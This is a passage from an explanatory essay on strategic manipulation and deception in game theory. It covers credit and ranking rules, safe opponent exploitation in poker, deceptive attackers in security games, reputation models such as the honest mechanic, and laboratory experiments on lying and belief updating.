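where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The designer wants each score to match the natural action. A higher β makes manipulation more rewarding, so the data reflect gaming ability more and relevance less.

A naive designer estimates the rule from data produced before people had a reason to manipulate it, and gets a sensitivity of 1. When people adjust to the rule, the data become less reliable, so a new estimate gives a lower sensitivity, and people adjust again. The process can settle at a fixed point, where the rule is the best response to the data it generates. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the fixed point is a sensitivity of 0.7. A designer who can commit to a rule does better with a sensitivity of about 0.6,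 even though the best response to the resulting data would be about 0.75.

To explain why, they divide the designer's average squared error into two parts. Information loss is the error that remains when the designer makes the best linear use of the data. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using the data in any other way. The table shows the results of their formulas when natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently, m is 1, and the constant is the best one for each sensitivity.

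| Rule | Sensitivity | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Misallocation loss is zero, its minimum, at the fixed point. A smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in sensitivity adds very little misallocation, but information loss falls steadily as sensitivity drops. Lowering the sensitivity by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces information loss by 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 of misallocation. Each further reduction adds more misallocation than the last, and below a sensitivity of 0.59 the added misallocation outweighs the drop in information loss. At 0.59, the total error is 9% lower than at the fixed point, while the naive rule does no better here than ignoring the data.

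This argument for a small reduction works only if people adjust smoothly, and adversaries in the partner example don't. At a prior of 0.45, a player who trusts 90% of deliveries instead of all of them still faces every adversary and earns 0.09 instead of 0.10. The player gains nothing from caution until the rate of trust falls far enough to make cheating more attractive.

Frankel and Kartik's result also depends on people differing in gaming ability. If every website owner manipulated equally, the designer could subtract the same amount from all sites and recover each site's relevance exactly, so commitment would add nothing. The result can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in later courses. In the case above, the designer should respond more strongly than at the fixed point if gaming ability makes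 up more than 38% of what the score should measure. The same can happen if the designer wants people to put effort into the action, as an employer does when the data are an employee's output.

The people with the worst natural actions may also be the most eager to manipulate, and this seems likely when some of them are adversaries. Frankel and Kartik give the example of unscrupulous sellers who buy fake reviews and cut corners on quality. In that case, the best sensitivity is still lower than the sensitivity at any fixed point where it is positive, but it can be higher than the naive value of 1. Commitment can also help much more. In an extreme case, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

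Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several kinds of data should reduce the response most for the kinds that are easiest to manipulate. For example, if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit the borrower is using, a credit score could give relatively more weight to credit history and less to credit use.

### Exploiting a weak opponent safely

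When one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. This safe strategy may earn much less from a weak opponent than a strategy aimed at that opponent's mistakes. A player who suspects a particular weakness therefore has to decide how far to depart from the safe strategy.

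In the earlier example of a $100 bet into a $100 pot, the opponent's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and a player who calls half of the bets earns at least $25 a hand on average. Suppose the opponent now bets every hand for an hour. Half of those bets are bluffs, so a player who called them all would earn $50 a hand on average. But once the player starts calling every bet, the opponent can stop bluffing, and the player's average falls to zero. Setting this trap costs the opponent nothing, because bluffs break even against a player who calls half the time.

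*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the danger that an opponent teaches a player a false pattern and then exploits the player, and credits the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm with identifying this danger. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. An earlier paper had conjectured that this was impossible, but *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that it can be done when the opponent makes what the paper calls gifts.

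A gift is a choice that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against a player following the equilibrium strategy. As Jeary and Turrini explain, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms track the total value of the gifts received. The player can risk that amount in later rounds and still expect to get at least the value of the game.

In the poker example, an opponent who fails to bet an unbeatable hand is giving a gift, because the bet would have won them another $50 on average. That covers two hands of calling every bet, which risks $25 a hand. Constant bluffing is not a gift, because it costs the opponent nothing against the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, no gifts are possible because every strategy breaks even against someone who chooses at random. A player therefore can't exploit a predictable opponent without some risk.

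A player can also accept a small, fixed risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that records how often an opponent takes each action and assumes a weakness only when the frequencies clearly differ from equilibrium. The program then computes a counter-strategy and, before using it, calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a limit, here 0.15 chips a hand, the program tries a more cautious strategy. Because this check does not use the program's model of the opponent, a mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its worst-case loss above the limit.

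Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, against an opponent that first displayed a false weakness and then played the best response to whatever the program did. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit.

A cautious response can keep much of the potential gain. Against one opponent whose strategy was fully known, a compromise between equilibrium and full exploitation achieved 46% of the maximum gain with only 6% of the exposure. However, the player must compromise within each decision. When the program chose between the equilibrium strategy and full exploitation with equal probability, the worst possible opponent could win 2.04 chips a hand. A response that used the same information but hedged throughout limited this to 0.15 chips.

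Collecting enough evidence takes many hands. Against 24 opponents, the limited program gained an average of 0.21 chips a hand in the last fifth of 800 hands, while a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have gained 1.17. Of the 12 opponents who made many small mistakes instead of a few obvious ones, the program exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

These guarantees are less useful when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. In the partner example, a player facing a prior of 0.6 can guarantee only a payoff of zero, by refusing everyone. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to such games by having the player assume that the opponent is rational with a set probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. The player still has to choose that probability.

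### Defenders who learn from attacks

Security agencies that use past attacks to plan their defences can be misled similarly. Wildlife rangers, for example, can learn from signs of poaching where a group prefers to hunt. Poachers who realise this can start by hunting somewhere less profitable to draw patrols away from the places they value most.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, simulate this over two or three rounds. A defender with too few guards to cover every target faces an attacker whose type, meaning how much it values each target, is unknown. After every attack, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the attacker's type, then moves the guards. Nguyen and colleagues generated the payoffs at random and averaged each result over 220 games.

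In the first of three cases, the attacker always chose the target that was best at that moment, as the defender assumed. In the second, the defender made the same assumption, but the attacker planned ahead and was willing to deceive. The attacker gained a great deal and the defender lost heavily. In the third, the defender expected deception and both sides played an equilibrium, which removed most of the attacker's extra gain and the defender's extra loss. The defender used Bayes' rule in all three cases, so the improvement came from allowing for deception in the likelihoods and planning the defence accordingly.

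An attacker was most likely to deceive when the prior probability of its true type was intermediate. Deception was rarer when that probability was near zero or one, where a single attack could do little to change the defender's belief. It was more common when there were more targets, which offer more ways to mislead, and less common when the defender had nearly enough guards to protect every target.

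A defender may remove the attacker's reason to deceive by committing to a strategy, for example by announcing the probability of guarding each target before every round. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the attacker never deceives, provided there are two targets, two types of attacker and one guard, and the defender doesn't randomise over what to announce. They have not extended the proof to larger games, and other equilibria may exist. Even without commitment, their program took more than 24 minutes to solve a three-round game with five targets.

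### Keeping the rule, and who pays for it

A committed rule is hardest to keep when it is working, because every partner who delivers under the quarter rule is honest and each refusal gives up a certain gain of 1. Each exception an employee made would look sensible, but once partners noticed, adversaries would start delivering and the exceptions would lead to losses. To prevent this, the player could give the decision to someone with no power to make exceptions, or publish the rule so that breaking it would be embarrassing. Partners also need to know about the lottery and believe the player will follow it, or it won't deter adversaries.

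Competition makes commitment harder still. Suppose the prior is 0.45 and a partner whom the player refuses can take proof of delivery to a rival who trusts everyone with such proof. Every adversary then delivers, because delivering is sure to gain it 1. The quarter rule now earns the player only 0.025 per encounter instead of 0.14, and the player would do better to trust every delivery, as the rival does. Frankel and Kartik similarly argue that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. They suggest that government intervention could improve on this, and that collusion might too. In their view, admissions may also become less accurate as colleges compete more for students.

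Committing to the quarter rule can hurt honest partners more than it helps the player. At a prior of 0.45, every honest partner gets the large deal in equilibrium, but only one in four gets it under the quarter rule. If the large deal is worth 1 to an honest partner, honest partners together lose 0.41 per encounter, while the player gains 0.04. Above a prior of one half, the player trusts only a quarter of deliveries in equilibrium too, so commitment helps the player without hurting honest partners.

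### An honest mechanic who looks dishonest

In the partner example, honest partners always do the right thing, whatever rule the player uses, but in other situations a suspicious rule can change how honest people behave. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which an honest expert's concern to look good eliminates everything the expert and customers could have gained from dealing with each other.

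In *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008), the expert is a car mechanic who serves one customer after another. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether they were necessary. The payoffs are a gain for a correct repair, a larger loss for a wrong one, and zero if the customer stays away.

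Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct repair is worth 1, a wrong one costs 2, and 1% of mechanics are bad. A bad mechanic's repairs are right half the time, so each one costs the customer 0.5 on average. If good mechanics are honest, hiring is worthwhile as long as the probability of a bad mechanic is no more than 2/3. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Eight in a row raise the probability from 1% to 72%, which is above 2/3, so customers stop coming.

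Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them necessary, and the next customer also needs one. Replacing it would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic is not bad. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a sufficiently patient mechanic will do the tune-up. The eighth customer can foresee that, whatever the car needs, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine. The customer would lose 0.5 on average either way, and so won't hire the mechanic.

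Customers will therefore stop coming after seven replacements, so a mechanic who has made six is in the same position. The argument works backwards to the first customer, who doesn't hire the mechanic either, even though 99% of mechanics are good.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, shows how patient the mechanic must be before they will do the wrong repair to clear their name. With these numbers, the wrong repair lowers the mechanic's payoff once by 3, from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2, and a cleared name is worth 1 at every later visit. The mechanic will therefore do the wrong repair if each visit is worth more than three quarters as much to them as the one before. If we drop the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, some may hire the mechanic occasionally, but a good mechanic's average payoff still shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more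 patient.

Ely and colleagues find two main conditions for this kind of collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to hire the expert must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. They suggest that doctors and stockbrokers can be in this position. Letting customers see how repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. The problem is solved if a large enough share of mechanics would never do a wrong repair, but if both these mechanics and bad ones are rare, they must vastly outnumber the bad ones.

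Soraperra and Suvorov, in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, also found this behaviour in the laboratory. Participants acted badly to protect their image when that image would affect their later earnings, but not when only their image was at stake.

Each customer in the model cares about a single visit and has no reason to consider how refusing affects the mechanic's behaviour. Suppose instead that one customer owns all the cars and promises to keep hiring the mechanic whatever the record looks like. A good mechanic then has no need to protect a reputation and does every repair correctly. By ignoring evidence that would have been informative, the customer earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.985 a visit. Ely and Välimäki show more generally that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. However, *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert*, a 2025 seminar paper, describes a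 similar breakdown even with a long-lived customer, where the doubt is about the expert's knowledge.

Forgetting has a similar effect to a promise. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers who see only a few recent repairs never learn enough to change their decisions, so the mechanic has no reason to do the wrong repair. Any memory long enough for customers to learn something useful also tempts the mechanic into wrong repairs.

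### Choosing among the responses

The player can ignore the action, commit to a rule, lower the stakes, or look for evidence the opponent can't influence. The table compares these options for the partner example at a prior of 0.6, where the player earns nothing in equilibrium.

| Response | Average payoff | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delivery and refuse everyone | 0 | nothing |
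| Trust just under a quarter of deliveries | 0.10 | partners who know and believe the rule |
| Cut the large deal to just under a quarter of its size | 0.10 | a limit that the player can't lift later |
| Use a free check that exposes half of adversaries | 0.10 | a check that adversaries can't influence |
| Use a free check that exposes 80% of adversaries | 0.40 | a check that adversaries can't influence |

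Ignoring the action is best when the prior is far enough on the trusting side of the decision threshold. At a prior of 0.3, trusting everyone earns 0.40, while the quarter rule earns less than 0.20. The player may also do well to ignore the action when honest opponents would have to act badly to look trustworthy, as the mechanic does, provided the player can tolerate dealing with an occasional adversary.

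When the prior is near the threshold or on the suspicious side of it, the player should first look for independent evidence. A good enough check also changes how adversaries behave. If it exposes 80% of them, delivering is worth only 0.2 to an adversary, so they all cheat on the small deal. The player can then trust every partner who delivers and passes, provided the check stays in place even though it no longer catches anyone.

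If no such evidence is available, lowering the stakes is usually easier than running a lottery. If the large deal is cut to just under a quarter of its full size, it isn't worth waiting for, so adversaries cheat on the small one. The player earns the same as under the quarter rule and doesn't have to refuse any partner who delivers. But the player will still be tempted to offer the full deal unless something outside their control limits its size. The lottery is more useful when the deal can't be divided, as with a job or a licence, and when the player meets enough partners for the rule to become known.

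The player can also combine these responses. If a check exposes half of adversaries and the player cuts the large deal to just under half its size, delivering is worth slightly less than 0.25 to an adversary, so adversaries cheat immediately. The player then earns 0.20, twice as much as from either the check or the quarter-sized deal alone.

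## How people update and deceive in experiments

The response rules in the last section assume that adversaries work out their best reply and that players can foresee it. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions because the researchers decide what each person is paid for and know afterwards who lied.

### A lie saved for the fifth period

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) introduces its experiment with the story of a waiter called Vincent. He would tell the first customer in a large party that the starter they had chosen wasn't good that evening, and suggest a cheaper one. This won the table's trust, so he could later recommend an expensive wine. Ettinger and Jehiel ran a laboratory version of this tactic in Paris with 417 people, mostly students.

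Each receiver faced the same sender for 20 periods. In every period a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it only to the sender, who sent the receiver a true or false message about it. The receiver then named a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the computer's pick, and learned whether the message had been true. Because the payment depended on the squared error, the receiver's best answer was the probability they gave to the pick being 1. For example, a receiver who saw the message "1" and thought a lie 30% likely should have named 0.7. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

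In the main version, one sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. Receivers knew these proportions and that human senders lied in half of the periods on average, but they did not know what the senders were paid for. The experimenters ensured this average by giving each human sender a fixed number of lies to tell, between nine and eleven.

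In the experiment, 28% of human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, compared with 14% in equilibrium. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, while senders who lied earlier averaged 292. In equilibrium, the two tactics would earn the same.

The tactic worked because receivers did not become wary at the right moment. The table shows how much a receiver who has seen only true messages should doubt the next one, both in equilibrium and under the simpler assumption that human senders lie at random half the time.

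| Period | Doubt in equilibrium | Doubt if people lie at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Real receivers' doubt about the sender averaged 0.33 at the start and drifted down to about 0.29 in the fifth period, with no jump. By then 212 receivers had seen four true messages. A program had sent them in 100 of these cases, and nearly all of the other 112 senders were about to lie, so the right level of doubt was about 0.53. In the earlier periods receivers doubted too much, as their doubt fell more slowly than the senders' behaviour justified.

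The average combines two kinds of receiver. Among those who had seen four true messages, 57% increasingly trusted the sender through the fifth period. Another 24% grew more trusting for four periods, then became more cautious in the fifth. The cautious group earned 695 points over the five periods, and the trusting group earned 615.

Ettinger and Jehiel get the best fit from a model in which a quarter of people on each side reason strategically. The other senders lie at random, and the other receivers expect them to. The match with the senders is a weak test of the model, because the researchers chose one quarter to reproduce the 28%. But the same quarter also comes close to the share of cautious receivers, and the model predicts that caution gains a receiver 80 points, close to the observed difference of 79.

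### Where the model fits and where it fails

Several variants of the game each changed one feature. The table compares how many human senders waited until the fifth period to lie.

| Version | Equilibrium | Observed | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 28% | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a truthful program | 7.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% | 30% |
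| Receivers know what senders are paid for | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% | 18% |

Halving the share of truthful senders should have made the tactic about half as common, because a good record is less convincing when few senders are honest. It made almost no difference, as the model with a strategic quarter predicts. The version with the heavier fifth period is harder to interpret, because deception became less common there while equilibrium predicts an increase. However, the observed 19% is close to the equilibrium figure and well below the 27% that the rival model predicts.

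Neither theory explains the results of the shortest version. In equilibrium, the fifteen later periods should not affect the first five, yet the tactic almost disappeared without them. About 5% of people used it, close to the 3% expected if they had lied at random. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game. This version also had no fixed number of lies, which could have contributed. The failure matters for the four-deal example because the patient adversary betrays the player on the last deal, so the example resembles this version more than the main one.

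Playing the main version repeatedly did not by itself make receivers more careful. In the first two games, 56% kept growing more trusting, and the share was the same in the fifth. But in the last two games, 30% of receivers who had already encountered the tactic were cautious, compared with 3% of those who had not. When receivers also knew what senders were paid for, the figures were 60% and 17%, and the tactic stopped earning senders extra from the third game onwards. These comparisons involve small groups, but they suggest that receivers learn more from a betrayal when they can see the sender's motive.

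### The prior that lenders brought with them

In an earlier experiment, players seemed not to accept the prior they were given. In Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), one borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see what had happened before. In one version, described in Schmidt's *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), a lender got 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and got 10 for refusing the loan. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 without a loan. One borrower in three had different payoffs and preferred to repay.

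Lending is worthwhile only if repayment is at least 79% likely. The thresholds follow the same pattern as in the chain-store game: lenders require a probability of 0.79 that the borrower is reliable in the last round, 0.79² in the round before, and so on. Ordinary borrowers should therefore repay for three rounds and begin to default some of the time in the fourth.

Camerer and Weigelt found that play became roughly like this after many repetitions, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer. They could explain the difference by assuming that lenders had a "homemade prior", a belief that 17% of ordinary borrowers would also behave as if they preferred to repay. This raises a lender's initial probability that a borrower is reliable from 0.33 to 0.44. A borrower with a better starting reputation can wait longer before risking it, so with these payoffs the first defaults move from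 the fourth round to the fifth.

The estimate was close to 17% in three versions of the experiment, including one in which the experimenters gave no borrower a reason to prefer repaying. Such close agreement would be surprising if the idea were wrong. But Schmidt points out that each estimate used data from only one round, the first with a significant number of defaults. When he fitted several models to all the rounds, some corrections of this kind described the data well, but their size varied between experimental designs.

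Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a harder test of the theory. They got similar results with the original payoffs, then reduced what a borrower gained by defaulting. In equilibrium, this leaves the default rate unchanged and makes lenders lend less often, because a borrower who is less tempted needs a smaller chance of future loans to keep repaying. Schmidt reports that both predictions failed. A homemade prior cannot reconcile the theory with these results, since borrowers responded to the change in a direction it rules out, and the priors estimated from the two experiments also differed.

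The two experiments also differed in that Ochs and Neral used six rounds instead of eight and kept the same lender with the borrower throughout. Equilibrium theory predicts the same behaviour from one lasting lender as from a series of new ones. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, an experimental study of chain-store and buyer-seller games, found that lasting opponents challenged a reputation much more often. People building a reputation were more predictable than equilibrium requires, so their past behaviour was more informative. A lasting opponent can use what a challenge reveals in later rounds, whereas a newcomer bears the cost of a challenge that benefits only later opponents.

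Evidence from other games is mixed. Schmidt reports that Jung, Kagel and Levin saw companies build reputations in the chain-store game even when the experimenters had created no tough companies, but that a homemade prior did not explain how play departed from equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey, however, found a similar bias in beliefs in another game. People probably bring expectations into the laboratory that the instructions don't remove. There is much less support for using 17%, or any other fixed figure, to predict what they will do in a new situation.

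### Lies that nobody can catch

In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, the first lie exposed the liar. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, let people choose how easy their lies would be to catch. In each of 27 rounds in Lyon, a project manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and told an investor, truthfully or not, how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest, and then both saw one of the cards, picked at random. If it showed a star, the investment succeeded. Managers earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

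A manager who claims three stars but has fewer can be caught, because a blank card disproves the claim. A claim of two stars is consistent with either kind of card, so Tergiman and Villeval call it a deniable lie when the manager has one star or none.

In one experiment, 42 managers met a new investor at random each round, while 39 kept the same investor throughout. Keeping the same investor reduced the share of untrue announcements from 50% to 31%. Among managers who lied at least once, those with the same investor rarely made false claims of three stars except when they really had two. Deniable lies were about as common in both groups, at 47% of the opportunities for them with the same investor and 52% with new ones. The share of these managers who told the truth about three stars and otherwise told only deniable lies was 47% with the same investor, compared with 9% with new ones.

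Tergiman and Villeval describe this as replacing detectable lies with deniable ones, which fits the strategies but only partly fits the individual announcements. When managers had one star, claims of three fell from 26% to 3% and truthful claims rose from 28% to 50%, while claims of two stayed almost the same. So at first, the threat of being caught mostly made managers more honest. Deniable lies became more common as the game went on, rising from 36% of opportunities in the first nine rounds with a fixed investor to 55% in the last nine.

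This makes a clean record much weaker evidence. The paper's percentages imply the following numbers of managers:

| | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Never lied | 7 | 1 |
| Lied but never caught | 7 | 25 |
| Lied and caught | 28 | 13 |

Among managers with no detected lies, half of those with changing investors had never lied, compared with only one of the 26 with a fixed investor. Such a clean record multiplied the odds of complete honesty by five with changing investors and by about 1.5 with a fixed one. Complete honesty is a strict standard, because a single deniable lie in 27 rounds violates it, and managers with fixed investors told fewer lies overall. But a clean record was least informative with a fixed investor, where managers had the strongest reason to keep one.

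Investors reacted mainly to proof of a lie. With a fixed manager, they invested only 16% of the time after catching a lie, but 63% of the time after an equally bad result that didn't prove the manager had lied. Among managers who had a fixed investor and lied at least once, those who told only deniable lies averaged 203 tokens a round, and the rest averaged 172. Investors also allowed for some exaggeration. They invested after 73% of two-star announcements, whereas 97% of the same people had chosen to invest when they knew that a two-star report was true.

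They made less use of the pattern of announcements, which provided evidence that no single card could. An honest manager would on average report no stars or one star half the time, but managers with fixed investors did so only 28% of the time. If one manager followed the average pattern for all 27 rounds, the announcements alone would typically favour exaggeration over honesty by about 15 to 1. A player who can't check individual claims can still compare how often the other side makes favourable claims with how often such claims should be true.

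Investors earned about the same with a fixed manager (154 tokens) as with changing ones (152), and would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth. In a further treatment with 72 people, where managers could not make announcements, investors earned 137. The announcements therefore helped investors even though most managers lied, mainly because investors could believe the low ones.

The size of these effects depends on the payoffs. Investing was profitable on average even for someone who ignored every announcement, so lies did limited harm and punishing a liar was expensive. Tergiman and Villeval also note that lying in the laboratory broke no law or professional code.

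### Predicting how someone else will update

Someone who stages an action has to predict what the other person will conclude from it. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, studied this skill in an online experiment with 603 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, saw a signal that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and estimated the probability again. Some then saw another participant's first estimate and signal and predicted that person's second estimate.

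People usually got the direction right but expected others to end up closer to one half than they did. Suppose someone thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true, then sees a signal with 90% accuracy that it is false. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 31%. Agranov and Detkova's estimated weights imply that a typical person ends up at about 44% and that an observer expects 37%. If the signal supports the statement instead, Bayes' rule gives 97%, a typical person ends up at 85%, and an observer expects 80%. Most of the observer's error comes from underestimating how much weight other people give to their own priors. A manipulator who made the same error would be too optimistic about winning over a suspicious player with one piece of good evidence.

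In another part of the experiment, participants predicted someone's average belief without knowing which signal the person had seen. When participants shared the person's prior, they expected the average to stay close to that prior, as the averaging rule requires. When their priors differed, they expected information to bring the other person closer to their own view. But they expected a 90% accurate source to do this only slightly better than a 65% accurate one, unless the priors were more than 40 points apart. A manipulator who thinks this way might settle for weak evidence when it is easier to produce.

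Nobody in this experiment had a reason to mislead anyone, so these are guesses about how the errors would affect deception. Vincent also needed a less precise prediction. He only had to foresee that good advice would raise trust, which most participants could predict.

### From the laboratory to real encounters

Agranov and Detkova's participants moved too little in response to evidence, while Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers trusted too much when it mattered most. The same person can make both errors. If human senders lied at random half the time, four true messages would divide the odds of a human sender by 16, from 4:1 to 1:4. A receiver who gives this evidence half its weight in log-odds divides them by only four and considers a human and a program equally likely, which happens to be nearly right. But if the receiver still assumes that a human lies half the time, the doubt in the fifth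 period is 0.25, close to receivers' actual 0.29 and far below the correct 0.53. Updating too little can compensate for an exaggerated view of the evidence, but the receiver still doesn't know which period the sender has been waiting for.

People get better at this with experience when they find out they were deceived. Receivers in Paris learned the truth after every message and repeated the game with new senders within about an hour and a half. Investors in Lyon never saw all three cards and made no fewer mistakes as the game went on. In a real relationship, the truth may take years to emerge.

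In the experiments with hidden types, the researchers also told players most of what a real player has to work out. Receivers in Paris knew what share of senders were truthful programs, how often the others lied and which period would matter most. Their mistakes show how people use such information, but not how well they would estimate the share of adversaries themselves or notice a kind of opponent nobody had described. People may not even use the prior they are told, if lenders really do add a homemade one to it.

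Adversaries were also unusually common in Paris, where human senders with a motive to deceive made up 80% or 90% of all senders, so receivers had frequent chances to learn. Someone who meets one adversary in a hundred partners may go years without the kind of betrayal that made these receivers cautious. Ettinger and Jehiel add that newcomers keep replacing experienced people outside the laboratory, so a tactic that stops working on the same students after two games can keep working there.
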